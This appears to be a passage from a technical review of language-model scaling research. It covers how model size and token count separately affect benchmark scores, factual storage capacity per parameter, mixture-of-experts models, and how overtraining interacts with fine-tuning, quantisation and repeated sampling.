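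Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, had found a similar problem with model shape. They trained over 200 models with 5 million to 30 billion parameters on C4, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on examples of the tasks). Pretraining loss depended mainly on size, but scores after fine-tuning also depended strongly on the number of layers. One 32-layer model scored 79.9 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, while a 12-layer model with better pretraining loss scored 76.5. Tay and colleagues argue that loss can mislead a developer choosing between similar models, even if scores improve as loss falls over a wide range of sizes.

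More recent experiments support this. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model with 64 layers of width 2,048 to one with 256 layers of width 1,024, both trained on 250 billion tokens. Judging by their dimensions, the two models have almost the same number of parameters. The wider model had clearly lower loss but slightly worse benchmark results.

Changing the training method can also make pretraining loss a poor predictor of downstream performance, even when N and D stay the same. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tests different strengths of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. A billion-parameter model trained at 140 tokens per parameter had a higher loss with a strength of 1.0 than with 0.1 (2.706 compared with 2.609), but did noticeably better after fine-tuning. *Nexus* (2026) reports that a new method of adjusting the parameters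 improved benchmark results at nearly the same pretraining loss.

These studies show that models with the same loss can score differently if their shapes or training methods differ. They don't compare different splits between parameters and tokens, so they don't show that the split matters at a given loss.

In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) varied model size and data separately, but they trained on strings of symbols that represent molecules instead of ordinary text. They then tested the models on 36 tasks, such as predicting chemical properties. Larger models had lower loss and tended to do better on the tasks. More data also lowered the loss, but task performance improved only up to 2.7 billion tokens, and going to 5.3 billion helped little or made results worse.

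This suggests that a reduction in loss can improve task performance more when it comes from added parameters. But Sagawa and Kojima tested the effect of data on a model with only 4.87 million parameters. At that size, 5.3 billion tokens was already over 1,000 per parameter, and they went through the data four times. The flatness measure that Liu and colleagues proposed didn't reliably predict performance on these tasks either.

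For language models, Nakamura and colleagues' mixture-of-experts results are stronger evidence that a single loss doesn't capture both effects. Adding experts kept improving training loss and TriviaQA scores but eventually lowered GSM8K scores. A single loss can't explain this reversal between benchmarks. However, each model uses the added parameters for only some tokens.

Other recent studies found that loss was still a good guide. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) chose its training methods by loss alone and ran benchmarks only at the end. On those benchmarks, its best ensemble did over 9% better on average than its best model trained without extra regularisation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that loss on general text and loss on benchmark answers mostly give the same best batch size, while accuracy is much noisier. Some apparent disagreements between loss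 and scores may therefore come from noisy benchmarks, especially when models are small.

### How often do scores follow loss?

Even if models with the same loss get the same score, a forecaster still has to know how scores change as loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined this for 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' experiments. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or had no clear trend.

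This is a serious problem for forecasting, but most of these patterns don't show that N or D matters beyond loss. Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed near chance until loss fell to a certain level and then rose, but a score can follow that pattern and still be the same for all models with equal loss. If a score falls as loss improves, models with equal loss can still have equal scores, although the split with the lowest loss is no longer the best for that task. Gadre and colleagues' models were also small, so many tasks may have been too hard for them.

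The pattern can also depend on details of the test. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that another research group had used to test its own models. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but improved steadily in the other group's. One difference was that Gadre and colleagues used fewer answer options.

The text used to measure loss can even change which training data looks better. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. This is probably because C4 contains little code, so models trained on it predict code poorly without being worse at everyday language. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation,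 RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, and C4 looked better when it was measured on code. Forecasters who compare models trained on different text therefore need a validation text that suits the benchmark.

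## Why would parameters and tokens do different work?

A plausible explanation is that a model stores facts in its parameters, which have limited room, while the number of training tokens determines how often each fact appears in training. More text doesn't help once that room is full, and even a large model can't learn a fact that never appeared in the text. This would explain why Roberts and colleagues found that factual knowledge requires a lot of capacity. Methods of reasoning should take up less room, because a model can use the same method on many problems.

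### How many facts fit in each parameter

To measure this room, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of invented people. Each biography gives a person's date and city of birth, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. The researchers drew these details at random from fixed lists, except the place of work, which follows from the employer. Counting gender as well, there are about 2 × 10^14 possible combinations, so each person's details contain 47.6 bits of information. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.)

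They used the probabilities a model gave to the correct details to calculate how much it had learned, and ignored the other words in the sentences. For example, a birth city drawn from a list of 200 contains 7.6 bits of information. A model that gives the right city a probability of one half still lacks one bit, so it has learned 6.6.

The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. The number and width of the layers made little difference. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the maximum fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

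Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance of a fact an exposure, regardless of its wording. A single pass through the data can include many exposures to the same fact, since a large collection of web pages may mention the capital of the United States a million times.

Most of the stored facts were also usable. After the researchers fine-tuned models on questions about half of the people, the models could answer questions about the other half. In earlier work, the same researchers found that models trained on biographies that always used the same sentences could memorise them but answer almost no questions about them. The variety of the training text therefore matters as well as the number of exposures.

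### A model that runs out of room before it runs out of data

Suppose a developer has 4.8 × 10^18 operations to teach a model these details for a million people. Ignoring names, the details contain 47.6 million bits. If each biography is 80 tokens long (an invented figure), the developer could split the compute in any of these ways:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Exposures per person | Room for facts | Share of the information learned |
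|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 80 billion | 1,000 | 20 million bits | 42% |
| 100 million | 8 billion | 100 | 100 million bits | nearly all |
| 50 billion | 16 million | 0.2 | more than enough | at most 20% |

The smallest model has no spare capacity, so it would still learn less than half of the information if its developer trained it for longer or added more biographies of the same people. The largest model has plenty of spare capacity but is trained on only 200,000 biographies, so it can't learn anything about the other 800,000 people.

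A compute-only law can't describe this example, because the score rises and then falls as the model gets larger at fixed compute. The best model size also depends on how many facts there are to learn. With 10,000 people instead of a million, the 10-million-parameter model would have more than enough capacity for the facts.

### Memorising random text

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only predict them better than chance by memorising them. The researchers measured memorisation as the total information in the dataset minus the information still needed to reconstruct it with the model's help.

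The tested models had about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. As the dataset grew, each model memorised more until it reached a limit. With 16-bit parameters, the limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 for individual models. Using 32-bit parameters raised the average by only 9%, to 3.83.

Morris and colleagues' 3.6-bit figure and Allen-Zhu and Li's 2-bit figure measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes the first as a refinement of the second. Morris and colleagues count every token a model memorises. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the personal details, although their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences and connect each detail to a name. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two figures.

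The number of times a model sees each sequence may explain some of the rest. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences, or about 2 billion in total. A dataset just large enough to fill a million-parameter model has about 5,000 sequences, so the model sees each one about 400,000 times. With much larger datasets, the number of exposures limited memorisation here too. One model memorised about 45% less from 8 million sequences than from smaller sets, and the researchers expected it to memorise more with further training.

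*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found a much lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter. The exact capacity therefore depends heavily on the task and the training. A more consistent finding is that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 study that found the same for real facts. That study estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* relies on the link between capacity and parameter count to estimate model sizes that developers keep secret.

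Morris and colleagues also repeated their experiment with web text, which does contain patterns. The model's predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model that can't memorise every passage separately has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns.

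If this is right, extra tokens still help a model that has filled its capacity to memorise, because they push it towards patterns that apply to many passages. Nearly all modern models have filled theirs. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could memorise about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens.

### Why real models know less than they have room for

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7-billion-parameter model. They also quote Llama models' scores on world-knowledge tests, where the 7-billion-parameter model got 48.9% and the 70-billion-parameter one got 63.6%. If the smaller model already had enough room for Wikipedia, it's not obvious why a larger one should score higher.

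One possible answer is that other text competes for the model's limited capacity. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training tokens "junk", which were biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared less than once on average. Models that still saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful information as models trained with 100 exposures and no junk. Compared with that same baseline, the amount stored fell by a factor of 3 with 300 exposures and 1.3 with 1,000.

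When the junk instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it had no effect on how much the models learned about everyone else. Marking the useful biographies with a special token reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one. The researchers compare this to putting a website's name at the start of each of its pages, so that the model can learn which sites are worth remembering.

Real training text is full of details that nobody will ask about, so an ordinary model probably stores far less than 2 bits of useful knowledge per parameter. For the same reason, D is a poor measure of how often any particular fact appears in training. The facts in a quiz can appear far more often in one developer's training data than in another's, even if both train on the same number of tokens.

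A different answer is that larger models learn more from each exposure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that 7-billion-parameter models acquire facts more effectively than 1-billion-parameter ones. If so, more parameters can partly make up for fewer exposures, and the effects of room and exposures are harder to separate than in the worked example.

The capacity figures still suggest that, for fairly common facts, extra parameters should help more than extra tokens. If the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens and the 80-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion use the same mixture of text, the large model is trained on each fact a tenth as often. For facts that appear 1,000 times in the small model's training and 100 times in the large one's, the small model could store 16 billion bits and the large one 80 billion, five times as much. The large model's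 extra capacity may be of little use for facts that appear only a few times in its training.

### Shrinking a model affects facts first

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed parameters from trained models by pruning, which sets the least useful parameters to zero and adjusts the others to compensate, without further training. Their main tests used two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters.

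The researchers tested recall of facts separately from use of information in the prompt. They asked some questions with no supporting text and others with a passage that contained the answer. For a third set, the passages contained made-up answers, so a model had to use the passage instead of its memory. They also gave models 32 examples of a numerical rule and asked them to apply it to a new case.

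The table shows how much they could prune before accuracy, averaged over the four models, fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Share of parameters removed |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, from memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA, with a passage | 50% |
| Natural Questions, with a passage | 60% |
| Questions with made-up answers in the passage | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule | 60% |
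| Learning a rule from a small neural network | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree | 70% |

The order was the same with a different pruning method and with Pythia models, though the exact shares differed. Making the linear rule harder by using eight numbers per example instead of four didn't make the models more sensitive to pruning.

Average loss is a poor guide to these differences. Removing 60% of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's parameters raised its loss on web text by about 0.42, nearly eight times the loss gap between the two models in the running example. Yet its average accuracy on the linear rule, Natural Questions with a passage and several other tasks stayed within 5% of the original value.

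Jin and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while a small set of parameters can handle many kinds of learning from the prompt. They didn't test this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li's later experiments support the part about facts but didn't cover learning from the prompt.

Pruning also differs from training a smaller model. A model trained at full size may spread its facts over all of its parameters, whereas one trained with fewer parameters could store those facts differently. Jin and colleagues therefore compared OPT models of different sizes, which Meta had trained on the same number of tokens. Going from 30 billion to 13 billion parameters reduced accuracy on questions answered from memory by more than 5%. When the questions came with a passage, the drop stayed within 5% even at 6.7 billion parameters.

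This second comparison is consistent with the compute-only assumption. By the 6ND formula, the 6.7-billion-parameter model used 22% of the compute of the 30-billion-parameter one, so the smaller models may have learned fewer facts because they had less training compute. Accuracy when the passage is provided might depend less on compute. To show that size itself matters, researchers need to change the number of parameters while keeping compute the same.

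### Mixture-of-experts models separate storage from compute

In a mixture-of-experts model, compute depends on the number of active parameters, but facts can be stored in all the parameters. Suppose a developer uses 15 trillion tokens to train a model with 80 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each token. This takes as much compute as training the dense 8-billion-parameter model in the running example. Both models have the same D and active N, so even a law with separate terms for N and D predicts the same score for both unless it also includes total parameters.

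Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models can use the inactive parameters for storage. They replaced part of each layer with 32 experts, so that only 8.8% of all parameters were active for each token. With 1,000 exposures, capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than in dense models, and with 100 exposures it was 1.5 times lower.

The mixture-of-experts model could therefore store almost nine times as much as a dense model with the same number of active parameters. If this also holds at much larger scales, the hypothetical 80-billion-parameter model could store about 120 billion bits, compared with 16 billion for the dense model with the same training compute.

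### Why extra experts might not help with reasoning

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, argue that adding experts improves memorisation much more than reasoning. They begin with two mathematical results about single-layer models.

Suppose a model must memorise n random inputs, each with an arbitrary yes-or-no label. There are 2^n possible sets of labels. A model with W parameters of c bits each has at most 2^(cW) possible settings, so it needs at least n/c parameters to be able to learn any set of labels. A dense model has to use all of them on every input. A mixture-of-experts model needs a similar total, but it can divide the inputs between its experts, so each expert memorises only a small share and far fewer parameters are active at a time.

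The reasoning problem is to decide whether two points in a network are connected through a third. Before the experts run, the attention step has to collect the relevant information into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. If the list is too short to hold it, the experts can't recover the missing information, no matter how many there are. Jelassi and colleagues prove that the width multiplied by the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) has to grow almost in proportion to the number of points. A dense model that is wide enough can solve the problem.

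These proofs show what single-layer models can represent rather than what they learn in training. Real models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the limit may not apply to them in the same way.

The researchers then trained 12-layer models on two artificial tasks. One was to memorise a phone book of up to 3 million entries, with five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The largest phone book that a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many. The other task was to find the shortest path between two points in a 50-point network that the model hadn't seen before. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

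### Do the results hold on ordinary benchmarks?

Jelassi and colleagues next trained 20-layer models with up to 2.1 billion total parameters on about 65 billion tokens. They trained one group of models on educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and another on mathematical text. All the mixture-of-experts models used two experts per token in each layer.

Mixture-of-experts models scored about the same as dense models with equal total parameters on factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, despite using far less compute. They scored lower than those dense models on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag and Winogrande, and on mathematics tests such as GSM8K and MATH.

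The dense models in the comparison on common sense and mathematics had much more training compute, so those results do not show a failure of mixture-of-experts models. Models with the same active parameters but different numbers of experts provide a more relevant test of the compute-only assumption. Among these models, factual scores kept rising with more experts, while reasoning scores levelled off. Training compute alone therefore does not account for a large part of what determines factual recall, but it leaves out less of what determines reasoning.

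All the models in each group had the same number of training tokens, so compute rose only when active parameters did, and this result doesn't show that reasoning depends on compute rather than on active parameters. The training text for the first group also included about a billion tokens from the benchmarks' training sets, which may have made the factual questions more like the phone-book task than they usually are.

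Extra experts also seemed to make models memorise more of their mathematical training data. Jelassi and colleagues compared accuracy on problems from the training data with accuracy on similar test problems. Among models with more than 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for mixture-of-experts models than for dense ones, even though all had trained on that set of problems only once. This might help explain why extra experts eventually lowered mathematics scores in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, though Jelassi and colleagues found a plateau rather than a decline.

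### Sparser models at equal compute

Neither of these studies adjusted the number of tokens when it added experts. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, instead held total training compute fixed and varied both model size and sparsity, the share of experts inactive for each token. At every budget, sparser models reached lower loss. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so the same compute could train them on more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in new experiments at five compute budgets.

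If a developer can't increase total parameters, for example because memory is limited, making the model sparser reduces its active parameters, and past a certain point the loss gets worse. The best sparsity is higher for larger models and lower for larger compute budgets. Stored parameters and extra tokens therefore can't fully replace active parameters.

Abnar and colleagues also compared the benchmark scores of models with the same pretraining loss. Sparsity made no visible difference on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but sparser models did worse than denser ones on reading comprehension. The researchers suspect this is because sparser models do less computation per token when answering. In a further test, asking models to reason step by step helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters, which supports this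 explanation.

Jelassi and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found that mixture-of-experts models were better than dense ones at factual questions and about equal at common sense and mathematics. The two studies' results conflict on whether sparse models are better at factual questions at a given loss. The text used to measure loss may explain the difference, since Jelassi and colleagues' mixture contained a lot of Wikipedia and training questions from the benchmarks. But in both studies, sparse models were relatively better at recalling facts than at some other skill.

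Jin and colleagues found that models could still use a passage after heavy pruning, which seems to conflict with the finding on reading comprehension. The two findings are compatible if a model can lower its loss either by storing more facts or by processing text better. A sparse model that matches a dense one's loss may rely more on stored facts, and so be worse at reading. Pruning may remove many facts, and so raise the loss, before it damages the ability to read.

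Ordinary benchmarks will often mix these effects. Many MMLU questions require a model both to remember a fact and to reason about it, and even a mathematics test requires some memorised formulas. The experiments with invented biographies and phone books show clearly that storage grows with total parameters, and the results on TriviaQA suggest that this matters for real factual questions. But a forecaster can't use these findings to work out how many points on MMLU an extra billion parameters would add.

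## Do the differences persist after fine-tuning, quantisation and repeated sampling?

The split between model size and training tokens still matters after pretraining, but the later steps favour different splits. Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it. They or their users may also quantise it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, and let it attempt a question several times or reason before answering. Fine-tuning and quantisation seem to harm heavily overtrained models more, which favours larger models trained on less text. Repeated sampling favours small models because each of their answers takes less compute.

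### Longer pretraining can make a fine-tuned model worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B (about a billion parameters) saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, scores kept rising with more training tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

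The compute-only assumption fails in a different way here, because the worse model had the same N and 30% more training compute. Laws with separate terms for N and D also fail. At a fixed N, the predictions of both the S-shaped law and the Chinchilla law move in only one direction as D grows, so neither can describe a score that rises and then falls.

The drops are small, though, and the clearest ones come from a single model, where they began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues didn't see the effect in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. The effect also depended on the task. When they taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining never hurt the new skill, but it eventually lowered scores on some benchmarks of the model's existing skills, such as PIQA.

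The copies also differed in learning rate, which falls during pretraining. To remove this difference, the researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the noise damaged its predictions of web text. Eventually the damage grew faster than the original model improved, so longer training made the noisy model worse. With more noise, this happened after fewer tokens. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

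Developers normally choose the fine-tuning learning rate that works best for the new task. When Springer and colleagues did this on six datasets, long pretraining still eventually made models worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning on four of them, including the mathematics and code datasets. It worsened performance on the new task itself for only two datasets, both text classification. The main harm from overtraining in these experiments was therefore that the model forgot more of what it could already do.

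### Is the number of tokens really the cause?

Springer and colleagues explain the effect with a simple two-layer linear network, which learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the error. But if someone then adds noise with variance v to every parameter, the new feature gives the noise another way to do harm, which adds about 2dvs to the error, where d is the network's width. The net change is

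2dvs − s² = (2dv − s)s

Learning the feature helps only if s is greater than 2dv. Later features are weaker, so training eventually reaches features whose learning makes the noisy network worse. Language models aren't linear, but the calculation shows how a model can keep improving while becoming more fragile.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) instead blame the falling learning rate. They argue that smaller updates let a model settle where the loss is sharp, meaning that small changes to the parameters raise the loss a lot. This is the opposite of the flatness that Liu and colleagues measured.

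They also fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at several learning rates. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained with lower rates kept more of their general abilities. This counts against the idea that small models forget only because they lack the capacity to learn anything new, since the learning rate doesn't change a model's capacity. Developers can therefore avoid some of the forgetting by using a lower learning rate.

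The learning-rate explanation fits the OLMo-1B results, where later checkpoints had lower learning rates. It fits less well with the small models, which all finished with a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with more tokens. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of the number of tokens. If the schedule is the main cause, a developer could overtrain a model without making it so fragile.

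### Quantisation does more damage at high ratios

Most developers train models with 16 bits per parameter. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits afterwards cuts the memory they need to a quarter, but it also raises the loss. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, model the increase as

δ = K × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where P is the number of bits after rounding and K is a constant. They fitted the law to models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The highest ratio was about 870 tokens per parameter. The law explained 97% of the variation in damage, and two other rounding methods gave the same pattern with slightly different constants. The researchers suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it.

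In the running example, the law predicts about seven times as much damage to the 8-billion-parameter model as to the 80-billion-parameter one at the same number of bits per parameter. Removing one bit per parameter multiplies the damage by 5.4, so the small model needs about 1.2 more bits per parameter to keep the damage equal. These figures are only illustrative, because both models are far larger than any used to fit the law. The small model still needs much less storage, with its parameters taking up 16 gigabytes without any rounding, compared with 40 for the large model at 4 bits.

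The law also implies that extra training text can make a quantised model worse. More tokens shrink the Chinchilla law's token term but increase δ, and the two effects cancel when

βB/D^β = 0.51 × δ

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the 8-billion-parameter model reaches this point when rounding adds 0.023 to its loss. If rounding adds more, stopping training earlier would have produced a better quantised model. According to Kumar and colleagues, reaching it at 8 bits would take an unrealistic amount of training text. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, they find the damage from rounding becomes noticeable at around 5 bits and dominates below that.

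Other studies partly agree. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that the damage from quantising saved copies of Pythia models grew as D^0.53, almost the same exponent. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) tested models with 74 to 595 million parameters, trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens, that adapted to 4-bit rounding during training. The error from rounding also grew with the number of tokens. This conflicts with another part of Kumar and colleagues' work, which treats rounding during training as a reduction in the effective number of parameters, regardless of the number of training tokens.

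*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) challenges the role of tokens more directly. In its experiments, models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens had about the same quantisation error once the learning rate had fallen. The error rose sharply as the rate fell, however long the model had already trained. When the rate was lowered gradually over the whole run, the error did vary with the length of training, but the peak learning rate had a larger effect.

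As with fine-tuning, the dispute is whether token count or the learning rate schedule explains the damage from quantisation. The Pythia results can't settle it, because the learning rate fell as those models trained on more tokens. Kumar and colleagues still found that damage grew with token count when they tried a different schedule, but only on their smallest model. Token count probably matters under common schedules, but a forecaster shouldn't apply the exponents from Kumar and colleagues to another developer's models. They also measured only loss, so the effect on benchmark scores is less certain.

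### A joint budget for training and answering

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best split when a model can attempt each question k times. (Nicholas Roberts also led the experiments at Meta on knowledge and code.) They set one limit on training compute and another on the compute for answering:

6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

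The model writes k answers, and generating each token takes about 2N operations, all of which count towards the second limit. A model a tenth as large can therefore make ten times as many attempts within the same limit. The second limit doesn't depend on the number of training tokens, so overtraining a model doesn't increase the compute it needs to answer.

They measure success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the running example, the small model gets ten attempts for every one by the large model. If the large model has a 40% chance of answering correctly, the small one needs a 5% chance per attempt to match it.

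Their first law adds a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions in a task. Since k = C_inf/(2N), a larger model gets fewer attempts and the last term grows. At a fixed training budget, the best split is where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

Without the last term, this is the Chinchilla condition. The last term is a further disadvantage of making the model larger, so the best N is smaller and the best D is larger. It shrinks as the answering budget grows, which should move the best split back towards Chinchilla's. However, Roberts, Cho and colleagues report fairly stable recommendations across the budgets they tried.

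Their second law predicts pass@k itself and allows for differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose a model has a 40% chance per attempt on one question and no chance on another. Using the average of 20% for both gives a pass@10 of 89%, but the true average is just under 50%. The law therefore describes the spread of success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

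pass@k = 1 − Beta(a, b + k)/Beta(a, b)

Beta is a standard mathematical function, and a and b depend on the loss that the Chinchilla law predicts from N and D.

### One budget with numbers

The researchers used 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, including 21 that they overtrained for this purpose. In one comparison, they allowed 2.56 × 10^19 operations for training and 2 × 10^9 for each token of an answer. The figures for four of the model sizes they compared under those limits are below.

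| Parameters (millions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 115 | 3,100 | 27 |
| 84 | 51 | 600 | 12 |
| 455 | 9.4 | 21 | 2 |
| 901 | 4.7 | 5 | 1 |

The next table gives pass@k for the best overtrained model on each task and for the Chinchilla-optimal model, with sizes in millions of parameters. The last four tasks are sets of 1,000 simple questions that other language models wrote.

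| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37) | 27.3% (455) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37) | 0.3% (901) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37) | 0.22% (611) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149) | 0.07% (611) |
| Simple facts | 14.6% (84) | 5.8% (901) |
| Simple arithmetic | 57.9% (37) | 18.4% (901) |
| Cause and effect | 8.1% (37) | 1.4% (901) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37) | 1.1% (901) |

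The overtrained model does better every time when compute for training and answering is held equal. Scores on the science tests are extremely low, probably because the model must produce the reference answer instead of choosing an option. Of the four sets of simple questions, only the one on facts has a best model size above 37 million parameters. This is consistent with facts needing more parameters, but the evidence is weak because the researchers overtrained too few models.

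Overtrained models also kept their advantage after fine-tuning on the three science tests. In one version, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% on SciQ, compared with 57.6% for the Chinchilla-optimal one. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning, which Roberts, Cho and colleagues connect to Springer and colleagues' finding. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the benefit of overtraining without removing it.

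These results apply only when someone can recognise the right answer among several. A programmer can run 27 programs through a set of tests, but 27 answers to a factual question are of little use to someone who can't check them. A benchmark that marks only one answer per question wouldn't show the advantage. The recommendations for large models are also extrapolations. Both laws favour far more than 20 tokens per parameter for training budgets up to 10^25 operations, but 10^25 is about 400,000 times the largest budget in the experiments.

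### Can reasoning make up for missing size on knowledge questions?

Reasoning before answering can help a model recall stored facts, so it may offset some of the disadvantage of being small. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, without searching the web. Each model has the same stored facts with reasoning on or off, so any gain comes from using them better.

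Reasoning improved pass@k for all three models on both question sets. With up to 100 attempts, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's result on SimpleQA-Verified in some cases. Most of the questions ask for a single fact, and the more complex ones didn't clearly benefit more, so the gains probably don't come from breaking problems into steps.

Part of the gain from reasoning came from extra computation alone. With its reasoning replaced by "Let me think." repeated to the same length, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 26.2% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The rest of the gain seems to come from recalling related facts. Giving the model a short list of facts from its own reasoning, after removing any that revealed the answer, recovered most of the gain with reasoning switched off.

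Gekhman and colleagues found that less capable models benefited more from reasoning, but they measured gains relative to each model's score without reasoning. On that measure, a 10-point rise is a 50% gain for a model that starts at 20% but only a 20% gain for one that starts at 50%. Larger relative gains therefore don't necessarily mean that reasoning closes the gap between small and large models. The three models also differ in much more than size, and the experiments didn't compare models with equal training compute.

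A small model can generate more reasoning than a large one with the same compute, but more reasoning doesn't always help. On SimpleQA-Verified, repeating the meaningless phrase stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens and then made results worse. Recalling related facts can also hurt accuracy when some of them are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly 41% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, but only 26% when at least one was wrong. The difference was smaller but remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

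A model that has stored fewer facts has fewer correct ones to use as cues for recall, and reasoning can't recover a fact the model never stored. In the running example, reasoning could help the 8-billion-parameter model with facts it has stored but doesn't reliably retrieve. The 80-billion-parameter model would probably keep its lead on facts the smaller model had no room to store.
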